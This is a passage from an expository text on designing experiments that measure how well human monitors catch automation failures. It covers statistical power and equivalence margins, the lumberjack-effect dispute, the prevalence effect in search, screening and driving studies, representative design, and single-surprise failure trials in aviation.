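To show that two displays perform about equally well, the tester assumes that they differ and looks for evidence against that assumption. She first chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. In an equivalence test, she tries to reject two hypotheses, each at the 5% level: that the new display is worse by at least the margin, and that it is better by at least the margin. She can do this by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin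 in both directions. A non-inferiority test omits the second hypothesis because it is acceptable for the new display to be better.

Under the equal split, and assuming independent events, the 90% interval for the difference between Hofer's displays runs from about −1 to +21 points. It contains zero, so the difference isn't significant at the 10% level. It also extends beyond 10 points, so with a margin of 10 points the head-up display isn't shown to be non-inferior. The experiment is therefore inconclusive.

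Showing that two monitors or displays perform about equally well takes many events. If both true miss rates are 30%, testing for non-inferiority with a margin of 10 percentage points takes about 260 independent events per condition for 80% power, and testing for equivalence takes about 360. With a 5-point margin, the figures are about 1,040 and 1,440. At the reviewer's event frequency, collecting 1,440 events would take about 12 years in each condition. The tester has to base the margin on the consequences of a miss and set it before seeing the data, because almost any study can meet the criterion for equivalence if the margin is wide enough.

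### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

Small studies also overestimate the differences they find. Suppose a new display cuts the miss rate from 30% to 15%, and a tester uses 30 independent events per condition. An observed difference has to be at least about 21 percentage points to be significant on the chi-square test. The true difference is 15 points, so every significant result in the right direction overstates it. By the normal approximation, about 28% of such studies reach significance, and their average estimate is 28 points, nearly double the true difference.

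The exaggeration arises even though the tester has done nothing wrong in any of these studies. It comes from paying attention only to the significant results, which happens when journals prefer them or when a manager hears only about the displays that "worked". The same applies to Hofer's comparison. With 96 events per display, a difference must be about 13 points to reach significance, so if the true difference was 10, any significant result would have overstated it.

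A follow-up planned from an overestimated published effect will include too few events. A tester who believes in the 28-point improvement would expect the miss rate to drop from 30% to 2%, and would calculate that she needs 26 events per condition when she actually needs 121. Her follow-up will probably show no significant difference, and readers may then wrongly conclude that the display doesn't work.

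### The lumberjack dispute

Small samples and null results are both problems in a long-running debate about the lumberjack effect. This is the claim that a higher degree of automation, meaning that the machine does more of the work, improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. The name comes from the saying that the bigger the tree, the harder it falls. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* against a study that did not find the effect.

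The meta-analysis gives much stronger evidence that more automation improves routine performance than that it makes people worse at taking over after a breakdown. Sixteen experiments measured routine performance, and its average rank correlation with the degree of automation was 0.51. Only nine measured how well people took over, and the average correlation was −0.34. Five of the nine correlations were negative. The p-value for that average was 0.03 on a one-sided test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would have given about 0.06.

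Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment and scored every non-significant difference as a tie. Scoring them as ties treats a failure to find a difference as evidence of equality, and probably hides real effects in small experiments. The analysis also gave every experiment equal weight, regardless of size. Its most striking result, a correlation of −0.90 among experiments that compared aids for analysing information with aids that choose the action, appears to rest on only two experiments, both from the same Berlin laboratory.

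*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports an experiment in which 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Some students had no aid. The others had one of three: the first diagnosed faults, the second also recommended repairs, and the third carried them out once the student agreed. Students with the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual control, but the tendency to follow an aid uncritically did not depend on how automated it was. If the four groups were equal, each had 14 students. Suppose each student met one wrong diagnosis and 3 of 14 in one group followed it. At least 10 of 14 in another group would have had to follow it for the difference to be significant on Fisher's test, so groups of this size give only weak evidence that the degree of automation has no effect.

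In 14 of the 18 experiments the participants were students, so the effect might not hold for professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for the effect with professional operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews of three each worked through four scenarios, one without automation and three with increasing degrees of it. The automation was a computerised procedure for testing the plant's pressure-relief valves. In every scenario one valve stuck open, and later disturbances exposed the fault again. The degree of automation had no significant effect on response times or task performance. Situation awareness, the operators' grasp of what was happening in the plant, seemed to improve with more automation (p = 0.01).

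Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The sample was small, and Jamieson and Skraaning had not reported the study's statistical power. The failure was in a valve, while the procedure software kept working. The study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test the trade-off between performance in routine operation and performance during failures. It measured awareness by asking operators which plant readings were important, but the lumberjack effect concerns whether they know the current readings. Finally, the operators' own ratings fit the effect, since they reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased.

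The objection about the valve is only partly right. The stuck valve also kept the automated procedure from going on to its next step, and faulty equipment underneath working automation has contributed to real accidents. A more serious weakness is that every crew met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so it can hardly have surprised them after the first. Even so, only some crews found the remedy. Others tried less productive approaches, and some never solved the problem. The 95% intervals for situation awareness overlap heavily across the four degrees of automation, but this doesn't count against the finding. The same eight crews worked under all four, and the intervals include differences between crews that the test removes.

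In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions. They rightly objected to calculating a study's power from the effect it observed, because that figure only restates the p-value. A result at exactly p = 0.05, for example, always has an "observed power" of about 50%. They also added data from two more scenarios and again found nothing significant (p = 0.78 for response time and 0.70 for task performance). They put the power of this larger analysis at 94%, but power depends on the size of the effect, and a study with 94% power to detect a large effect may have little power to detect a moderate one. An interval estimate of the difference, compared with a margin that matters to plant designers, would be more informative.

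With the original eight crews, a comparison of two degrees of automation has 80% power only if the average difference is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual differences, which is a very large effect. If the outcome were whether a crew dealt with the valve, McNemar's test would give a significant result only if at least six of the eight crews failed with high automation and succeeded without it, and none did the reverse. If high automation doubled the share of crews that fail, from 15% to 30%, eight crews would produce about one extra failure on average.

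Two other studies of realistic work have the same limitation. Calhoun and colleagues tested six people in 2009, who were slower with more automation when it was unreliable (p = 0.16). Metzger and Parasuraman tested 20 air traffic controllers in 2005, who tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid (p = 0.14). Neither result is significant, but both point towards the lumberjack effect, so it would be odd to count them against it. The nuclear study is reasonable evidence that more automation doesn't drastically worsen how professional crews handle this kind of fault, but it is hardly any evidence against the possibility that their failures double.

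## How the frequency of events changes what people detect

Detecting a fall in the miss rate from 30% to 15% requires 121 critical events per condition, which the reviewer would take nearly a year to encounter at the usual frequency. If an experimenter planted errors in half of the decisions, the reviewer would encounter that many in about four hours. But this would probably lower the miss rate, because people usually miss a larger share of the same events when they are rarer. This is called the *prevalence effect*, and it is often larger than the differences between displays or procedures that experimenters hope to find.

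### The effect in laboratory searches

Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look through pictures one at a time and report whether each contains a *target*, the thing they are looking for. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed baggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

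In the rare condition, each of 12 people judged 2,000 pictures to meet 20 targets, so the experiment took 24,000 judgements to produce 240 critical events. At a frequency of 50%, 480 judgements would have produced as many. Twenty targets are also too few to estimate one person's miss rate precisely, since someone who missed 6 of them would have a 95% Wilson interval of 15% to 52%.

In another experiment, Wolfe and colleagues mixed several kinds of target. People missed 11% of a kind that appeared in 44% of pictures, 25% of a kind that appeared in 10%, and 52% of the rarest kind, even though they were frequently finding other targets. So an experimenter can't add common failures to a test to keep people busy and expect a realistic miss rate for rare failures, or add rare failures and expect a realistic miss rate for common ones.

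### Why people miss more when events are rare

One cause is that people adopt a stricter criterion when events are rare, which is reasonable to some extent. Suppose a certain shadow on a scan is ten times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. If half of the women have cancer, a woman with the shadow has a 91% chance of having it. If 1% do, her chance is 9%. A reader who flags a scan only when cancer is more likely than not will flag the shadow in the first setting and pass it in the second. Whether the reader should pass it depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, the reader should flag anything with more than about a 1% chance of cancer, including this shadow.

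*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where 40% to 60% of displays contained targets with one where 1% to 30% did. The criterion was stricter when targets were rarer, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (interval 1.5 to 2.1). Sensitivity (d′) did not change reliably. The average shift is probably somewhat overestimated, because small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. But such a bias would have to be enormous to explain the whole shift.

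People may also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that a long run of correct "nothing there" answers makes people searching a picture give up earlier, sometimes before they reach the target. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found some support for a link between speed and misses, as people had been answering about a quarter of a second faster just before a miss than just before a hit.

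Haste doesn't explain everything, though. Fleck and Mitroff also report that when Wolfe's group penalised people for answering too fast, miss rates stayed fairly high. In an experiment whose abstract Schneier reprints in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, Wolfe and Van Wert put targets in 98% of simulated bags. People didn't rush to answer "target present", as they should have if they simply rush whichever answer they give most often. Their criterion still shifted towards over-reporting targets, and false alarms rose. For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects early quitting as the explanation.

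The remaining possible explanation for these misses is that, after hundreds of "nothing there" answers in a row, a person presses that key out of habit and notices the target a moment too late. Fleck and Mitroff tested this with 20 young adults who looked for tools among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Only half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of displays with a tool | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, correction allowed |
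|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before their corrections, the people with the extra key had missed 8%, 19% and 27%, much like the others. They had evidently seen many of the tools they "missed". Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity doesn't affect the miss rate when people can correct themselves, and suggested that experimenters might therefore safely add targets to such searches.

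That conclusion goes beyond the data. With correction, the miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%. The rise was not significant (p = 0.23), but with only ten participants, the experiment can't rule out a real doubling. Later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage found that the prevalence effect remained when people could change their answers. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) found the same with drivers, who watched dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether each contained a hazard. Although they could correct every answer, the drivers missed 34% of hazards when 4% of clips contained one and 18% when half did.

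The results probably disagree because a hammer among toys is unmistakable once seen. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people reported a tool that wasn't there in fewer than 1% of displays. A dark shape in a suitcase or a glimpse of a swerving car leaves more room for doubt, which a correction key doesn't resolve. The key would help a reviewer who clicks "approve" and realises a second later that the decision was wrong, but not one who looked at the decision and thought it was probably fine.

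Attention may also matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people's searches when targets appeared in 10% and 50% of displays, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis, because inattention should lower sensitivity, which hardly changed. It may apply best to long, dull tasks.

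### Cancers slipped into a clinic's workload

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether professionals, who have more at stake than students looking for hammers, also miss rare targets. They took 100 old mammograms, 50 with a visible cancer and 50 without, and gave each a fictitious name and identity number. They then added them to the normal workload of an American hospital's breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that the share of scans with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. Each case went to one radiologist, and together they missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%.

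Nine months after the last insertion, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours, knowing it was a study. They missed 12% of the same cancers. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six.

With only 50 cancers, the interval for the clinical miss rate is wide, from 19% to 44%. The published significance test (p < 0.005) also seems to treat about 300 readings as independent, although they come from six people reading the same 50 cancers. The difference is still unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the true laboratory miss rate were 5 percentage points higher than measured, a clinic with that rate would miss 15 or more of 50 cancers less than 2% of the time.

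It is harder to tell whether rarity caused the difference, because the two settings also differed in other ways, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that motivation can't be the explanation, because radiologists should try harder for what they believe are real patients. That is a fair point about effort, but the consequences of a flag also differed. A false alarm in the clinic means calling back and frightening a healthy woman, while one in the study session harmed no one, which gave radiologists a reason to flag more freely there whatever the prevalence. The false alarm rate was higher in the study session, 27% against 20%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

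For someone planning a test of monitors, the exact cause of the gap may not matter much. The miss rate was 18 points lower in a convenient test session with plenty of events than it was on the job. Evans and colleagues explain why nobody can compare the two event rates in the same setting. Radiologists would notice at once if a tenth of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory session with cancer in 1% of cases would require them to read thousands of normal scans.

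### Road hazards, continuous watching and a phone game

The driving experiments could vary how often hazards appeared and keep everything else the same. In the main version, 16 people each saw 20 hazards in 500 clips in one session and 220 hazards in 440 clips in another, and learned after every clip whether they had been right. They missed 40% of the hazards when hazards were rare and 18% when they were common, while the false alarm rate rose from 1.4% to 8.6%. When Kosovicheva and colleagues counted only the first 40 clips of the high-frequency session, which included about 20 hazards, the miss rate was still 19%, so the unequal numbers of hazards didn't produce the gap.

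A further experiment tested a lower frequency with 32 new people. They missed 37% of hazards at a frequency of 10% and 57% at 1%. Half of them had read a warning that people often overlook rare events, but the warning made no detectable difference. At 1%, each person met only five hazards, so one miss changed that person's miss rate by 20 percentage points. The 57% is based on only 160 hazards and is a rough estimate, but the results show clearly enough that people missed a larger share of hazards when hazards were rarer.

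Clips and scans come one at a time, whereas a lifeguard or a pilot watches a continuous scene. Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, point out that standard search experiments use still displays. The limited evidence on continuous watching concerns delays as much as misses, and a slow detection counts as a miss if the monitor has only a few seconds to act. Kosovicheva and colleagues describe a study in which people drove a simulator, reported every bus and motorcycle they saw, and were slower to report whichever was rare. People also responded more slowly to less frequent targets in experiments with items that slowly changed colour.

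None of these studies tested events nearly as rare as the reviewer's one in 1,000. To study events that rare, researchers needed far more data than a laboratory could supply. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* used records from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search luggage for forbidden items. The game supplied about 200 million trials, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of the ultra-rare ones.

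Mitroff and Biggs describe the relationship between detection and frequency as logarithmic, which means that each tenfold drop in frequency lowers detection by about the same number of percentage points. This relationship is the best evidence that the effect continues well below 1%. The 27% figure may not apply to real monitors, because a player who has almost never seen an item has had little practice in recognising it, and players lose only points by missing a bomb. But lack of practice also affects real monitors. Mitroff and Biggs give the example of architectural distortion, a sign of breast cancer that appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. A radiologist may know it from textbooks but hardly ever see it on a screen.

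### Feedback, and when rarity makes people report more

After every clip in the main driving experiment, the screen showed whether the answer was correct. When Kosovicheva and colleagues removed this feedback, the prevalence effect nearly vanished. People missed 27% of hazards at a frequency of 4% and 24% at 50%. Any remaining effect was probably modest, because the reported test implies an interval of roughly −5 to +11 points for the difference in miss rates. With feedback, the observed difference was 21 points. When people received feedback only on misses, they missed 26% of hazards at the lower frequency and 16% at the higher one.

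The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues also supports this. Criterion shifts were about one standard deviation larger in studies with feedback after every trial than in studies without feedback. The interval for that difference is wide, from 0.1 to 1.9, and the studies differed in more than feedback. Still, Caruso and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that a "nothing there" answer was right, and people learn from each confirmation that targets rarely appear. Feedback summaries at the end of a block seemed to have no such effect, but all the evidence on summaries comes from one publication.

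Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. In 2018 work by Levari and colleagues, described by Kosovicheva and colleagues, people sorted coloured patches into blue and purple. As blue patches became rarer, people began to call ambiguous patches blue that they would have called purple earlier. This widening of a category as its members become rarer is called *prevalence-induced concept change*. One explanation is that people who have answered "purple" many times in a row, and cannot check their answers, begin to suspect that they are being too strict about blue.

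*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) reports signs of both patterns in visual search. Rarity increased misses among the 106 people who received feedback, but increased false alarms instead among the 98 who didn't. That reversal is less common in search than in sorting. In most of the search studies that Caruso and colleagues review, removing feedback weakened or eliminated the shift towards strictness but did not reliably reverse it.

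The prevalence effect doesn't require feedback, either. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, and their participants' miss rate tripled. They told people before each set of displays how common the tools would be, but the drivers in the no-feedback experiment also knew that hazards would be rare, so that can't fully explain why the results differed. The kind of event probably matters more. People can miss an obvious tool because they press a key out of habit or give up searching, and neither depends on being told the right answer. But when they are unsure what they saw in a glimpse of a road, they have to judge how much evidence is enough, and feedback seems to change that judgement.

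If this is right, monitors who work quickly through clear-cut cases will miss a larger share of failures as failures become rarer, with or without feedback. Monitors who judge doubtful cases and regularly learn the outcome will become stricter about what they count as a failure. If they never learn the outcome, they may not change, or they may start flagging cases they would once have let through. Reviewers of automated decisions could belong to any of these groups, depending on whether the errors are obvious and whether they learn how their flags turned out.

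In many jobs, people learn about their false alarms because someone investigates what they flag, but they may never learn about the failures they missed. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers get similar feedback, since they often notice afterwards that they didn't need to brake. Frequent feedback about false alarms would presumably make people stricter about what they flag. This is a guess, because the partial-feedback experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which people heard only about their misses.

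### No correction factor carries over

It would be convenient to measure the miss rate with plenty of events and then multiply by a known factor. The studies so far give these factors:

| Task | Event frequency | Miss rate | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tools, Wolfe and colleagues | 50% → 1% | 7% → 30% | 4.3 |
| Finding tools, Fleck and Mitroff | 50% → 2% | 10% → 31% | 3.1 |
| The same with correction | 50% → 2% | 4% → 10% | 2.5 |
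| Reading mammograms, Evans and colleagues | 50% → 1% | 12% → 30% | 2.5 |
| Road clips with feedback, Kosovicheva and colleagues | 50% → 4% | 18% → 40% | 2.2 |
| Road clips without feedback | 50% → 4% | 24% → 27% | 1.1 |

Suppose the reviewer misses 10% of the errors in a test where half of the decisions are wrong. His miss rate with rare errors would be between 11% and 43%, depending on which row resembles his job. Sampling error and differences in frequency explain some of this spread, but the road clips alone give two very different factors for the same change in frequency. Multiplying the odds of a miss instead of the rate doesn't help, because those factors range from 1.2 to 5.7.

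In their meta-analysis, Caruso and colleagues calculated a prediction interval of 0.1 to 3.5 standard deviations for the criterion shift. This is the range in which the result of a new study should fall, so a new task could show almost no shift or one twice the average.

Small changes to the task also alter the size of the effect. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports that the effect was far smaller when people had to pick out the item most similar to a target on every trial, whether or not a target was there. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven other remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased the detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms.

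The table has no factors for frequencies below 1%, and the reviewer's frequency is 0.1%. Extending the factors that far depends on the shape of the curve, and the two largest bodies of data imply different shapes. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift grew roughly in line with the gap between the two frequencies in percentage points. If that held down to 0.1%, going from 5% to 0.1% would add little to the shift, because the gap from 50% would widen only from 45 points to 49.9. On the logarithmic curve from the phone game, the same step is a fiftyfold drop and would reduce detections more than the tenfold drop from 50% to 5%. Most of the conditions in the meta-analysis lie between 2% and 5%, so they provide little evidence about what happens at one in 1,000. The phone game covers such frequencies, so its curve is the safer one to plan with.

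The rarity of targets can change how much better one procedure is than another, although it may sometimes affect both alike. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, the correction key reduced the miss rate by 6 percentage points when targets were common and by 21 when they were rare. Testing the key only with targets in 50% of trials would have greatly understated its benefit for rare targets.

The frequency of hazards can reverse which group performs better. When half of the road clips contained hazards, people who received feedback missed 18% of them, and people who didn't missed 24%. When 4% of clips contained hazards, people who received feedback missed 40%, and people who didn't missed 27%. These comparisons are between separate groups of 16 people, and the 6-point difference could easily be chance. Still, an experimenter who tested only at 50% might have recommended feedback to reduce misses,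 and it would probably have increased them on the road.

### Representative design

The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued in the mid-twentieth century that experimenters sample people carefully but pay little attention to sampling situations. For example, a researcher studying drivers in general wouldn't test only racing drivers, but might test them only on video clips half of which contain a hazard, even though hazards are much rarer on real roads. Brunswik proposed *representative design*, in which the conditions in an experiment are a fair sample of the conditions to which its conclusions will apply. Features should occur as often, and in the same combinations, as they do in those conditions.

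Targets are far more common in laboratory searches than in real screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that screening finds three or four cancers in every 1,000 women, while a standard search experiment has targets in half or all of its displays. A fair test of a reviewer would match the real frequency of the automated system's wrong decisions and the real mix of errors. It would also keep the usual pace, feedback and consequences of flagging a decision, since the evidence suggests that several of these change how frequency affects people.

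The warm-up needs the same care. Caruso and colleagues report that bursts of frequent targets with feedback kept people's criterion lenient, meaning they were more willing to report a target, in later blocks where targets were rare. This could help improve detection, but a training session full of errors could also make people do better on the following test than they would on the job. Kosovicheva and colleagues gave everyone 40 practice clips before each session, half of them containing the target event, which may have reduced the effect they were measuring.

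A fully representative test keeps wrong decisions at their real frequency, so reviewers again encounter few of them. An experimenter can divide the work by asking 100 reviewers to check 1,000 decisions each, which takes about 17 hours per person. Together they would encounter about 100 wrong decisions, enough to estimate a miss rate of 30% to within about 10 percentage points, though about 37 of the reviewers would encounter none. The total labour is the same as for a single reviewer, about ten months of full-time work, but the results arrive within a week and describe reviewers in general.

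Even a test with 1,000 decisions is a compromise, because the person checking them hasn't had years to learn that nearly all decisions are sound. Experienced reviewers have, so they are the better choice if the experimenter can recruit them. If testing at the real frequency isn't practical, she can run the same task at two or three frequencies, say 10%, 3% and 1%, to see whether the miss rate is still rising at the lowest. If it is, the miss rate at that frequency is better treated as a lower bound for the rate on the job. When failures are so rare that most monitors will see at most one in their career, the most realistic test may be to show each person a single failure without warning.

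## Experiments with a single unexpected failure

A pilot who finds an aircraft on the runway during a simulated landing will probably look for one on every later approach, so only the first failure shows how well someone detects a problem they don't expect. If most people who monitor an automated system will see a failure at most once in their career, their responses to later failures in the same session are a poor predictor of how they will do at work. An experimenter who therefore counts only first failures has to recruit 60 people to get 60 data points.

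### Why surprise works only once

Newman and Foyle conclude from their review of cockpit studies that most failure-detection experiments can get only one valid data point from each pilot. They call it "highly questionable" to use more than one surprise encounter on the runway per pilot, because the pilots tested by Fischer, Haines and Price reacted faster the second time.

Experimenters usually have to hide the purpose of the study to surprise participants. In a 1982 flight experiment that Newman and Foyle describe, Newman and Quam told private pilots that the study measured how accurately they could follow a radio beacon. During the flight the safety pilot secretly closed a valve, and the gyroscopes driving the attitude and heading instruments slowly ran down. The pilots said afterwards that the failure had surprised them. In a 1995 simulator study, Smith and Chappelow cut the engine power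 of helicopter pilots who believed they were on a training flight. The pilots didn't know when the failure would come, but Newman and Foyle note that anyone in a training simulator is likely to expect an engine failure at some point. Because participants may expect even an unannounced failure, it helps to ask them afterwards what they had expected.

Repeating an event does less harm when it is common in real work. In 2000, Williams had other aircraft appear in three of six circuits around an airfield. Newman and Foyle accept that rate for ordinary traffic, which pilots see often, but not for runway incursions (aircraft or vehicles that shouldn't be on the runway) or uncharted obstacles.

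An experiment with a well-hidden failure can still give misleading results if the setting is artificial. In 1964 Naish deliberately misaligned a head-up display with the runway in a simulator, and all of his participants ignored the display and flew by eye. When a gyroscope error caused a similar misalignment during a real flight test in the 1970s, the pilot ignored the outside world and followed the display into a hazardous situation. Testers then deliberately misaligned the display in further flights, and those pilots followed it too. Each person encountered the misalignment once, among several normal runs. The flights involved a different task from Naish's, so the simulator may not fully explain the difference, but making the failure unexpected wasn't enough for his result to hold in real flight.

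### Putting the surprise last

A session with only one unexpected failure wastes expensive simulator time. *Improving Evaluation and System Design Through the Use of Off-Nominal Testing* (Foyle and Hooey, 2003) describes two ways engineers respond to this. Some allow a failure only on the last trial, to protect the data from normal operation, while others want one on nearly every trial. In one planned test of an alerting system, about 90% of the trials would have contained something to alert the user to, which would have made it a poor test of whether people notice rare events.

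Their own design is a compromise. About 80% to 90% of the trials are normal, so that participants come to expect the system to work and use it as they would on the job. The rest contain mildly or moderately disruptive events, except the last trial, which contains the only highly disruptive event so that it can't affect behavior on the others.

The experimenter rates in advance how much each event will disrupt the participant's task and later trials. Foyle and Hooey give examples from two experiments on taxiing at airports. In one event, a controller sent the aircraft to the wrong concourse and corrected the instruction if the crew hadn't noticed after 45 seconds. Foyle and Hooey rated the disruption as low because controllers often amend instructions. In another, an aircraft that was missing from the crew's electronic map crossed in front of them and forced them to brake. This startled the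 pilots, but they blamed a known weakness of airport surveillance and still trusted the map, so the rating was moderate. In the most disruptive event, the captain's head-up display showed a wrong route that the first officer couldn't see. One first officer sharply told the captain to communicate more. A crew that has just had such an argument, or has stopped trusting the display, can't go back to flying normal trials.

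The normal trials also help researchers interpret a miss, because a participant who taxied normally just before the event is less likely to have missed it through general inattention to the task.

Foyle and Hooey acknowledge that the final trial often lacks the statistical power to compare conditions, because each participant provides only one data point. With 12 pilots, six for each of two displays, Fisher's test would show a significant difference only if at least five pilots in one group missed the final event and none in the other did. They recommend the final trial mainly for what testers can learn by observing and questioning participants.

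The design also has a drawback: participants have already met several milder problems by the last trial. The final event may be the first of its kind, but it isn't the first sign that something can go wrong. The mild events are useful for studying how people cope with everyday disturbances, but an experimenter who mainly wants the miss rate for an unexpected first failure should leave them out, or at least run a second group without them.

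### Complacency experiments

Psychologists who study automation use *complacency* to mean that people check a system less carefully because they have come to rely on it. The first experiment to measure its effect on performance used repeated failures. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people completed four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The share of malfunctions that the routine detected stayed constant for some people, at a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

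After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability changed. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. A test in which people only monitor could therefore miss the problem.

The routine failed repeatedly, so these participants had plenty of evidence that it was fallible. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, tested whether the problem also occurs when the automation fails only once. One group did the steering, fuel and engine-monitoring tasks together, another did only engine monitoring, and a third did a simple visual monitoring task. People who did all three tasks were worse at detecting the single automation failure than at detecting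 engine malfunctions when they had manual control.

In the group with all three tasks and the group with the simple watching task, more people detected the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes of the half-hour session than in the last 10. People who only monitored the engines did equally well in both periods, but with one yes-or-no outcome per person, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed. A failure on the final trial always comes late, so its miss rate isn't comparable with that of a failure soon after the start. To estimate the miss rate for a long shift, testers need to let participants work for a long time before the failure.

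Half an hour is short compared with months of work alongside a dependable system. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, extended the exposure in two studies in which people flew manually while watching several displays for failures. Among other things, they tested whether people could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. This test was part of the second study, according to Bailey's (2004) dissertation from the same project, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*. Monitoring was severely impaired at realistic levels of reliability, and it worsened as people gained experience with the system and when the monitoring task was more demanding.

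Bailey and Scerbo also found that trust rose and monitoring worsened as reliability increased. Trust may make people watch less, but reliability could also affect trust and monitoring separately, because people who see fewer failures have more reason to trust the system and less practice at spotting them.

These experiments mostly concern automation that fails to report something. An aid can also give wrong advice, and Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared wrong advice with missing advice at the first failure, after participants had repeatedly used the aid while it worked correctly. Each participant has only one first failure, so comparing several kinds of failure this way requires a separate group for each.

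### A truck on the runway, then a plane

In *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues report detection counts for the same people at a first failure and the next one, which show how much the first affects detection of the second. At NASA, 60 people who weren't pilots flew the last five minutes of a simulated landing, after three practice runs with no vehicles near the runway. Twenty had full automation and only watched, 20 steered while automation controlled the speed, and 20 controlled both.

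A truck drove onto the runway about 10 seconds before touchdown. The screens went blank just before landing, and a questionnaire asked participants whether they had seen anything on or above the runway. Of the 60 participants, 42 (70%, interval 57% to 80%) missed the truck. They then flew the landing again, and a small plane entered the airspace above the runway. This time, 30 (50%, interval 38% to 62%) missed it.

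| | Missed the truck | Missed the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 17 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Partial automation | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| No automation | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| All | 42 of 60 | 30 of 60 |

Fifteen people missed the truck and saw the plane, while only three did the reverse. McNemar's test gives p = 0.008 for that split, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. But experiencing the first failure may not have caused it. Everyone encountered the truck first, and the plane may have been easier to see. People also learned from the questionnaire what to look out for, as Kennedy and colleagues intended. Showing half of the participants the plane first would have separated the effect of the object from that of the order.

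The miss rate fell by 40 percentage points with full automation but by only 5 points without automation. A t-test comparing individual changes in those two groups gives p of about 0.02. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that people who were only watching had spare attention to use once they knew they needed it, while people who were busy flying did not. The participants' workload ratings fit this explanation, since they rose on the second landing with full automation and fell in the other two groups.

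In the group with full automation, 85% of people missed the first event, compared with 75% in the group without it. For the second event, the figures were 45% and 70%. Neither difference is significant on Fisher's test, with 20 people in each group. But if people with full automation really do benefit more from a warning, an experiment that compares levels of automation using many failures per person will make full automation look better than it would be at a first failure.

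Kennedy and colleagues also report that people with partial automation were significantly more likely to see the truck than people with full automation or none. Fisher's test gives p = 0.04 for the comparison with full automation, but p = 0.19 for the comparison with no automation. The 70% miss rate shouldn't be applied to pilots, because the participants had made only three practice landings and didn't have to respond to the truck, only to report it afterwards.

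Drivers supervising automation can see a hazard and still fail to respond to it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had people supervise highly reliable driving automation on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the road. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%, interval 19% to 39%) crashed into the object while looking at it. Neither reminders to supervise nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented these crashes. A questionnaire like NASA's would probably have counted these drivers as successes, but they all missed the critical event if it is defined as something the monitor must notice and act on.

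### Ten pilots and 160 failures

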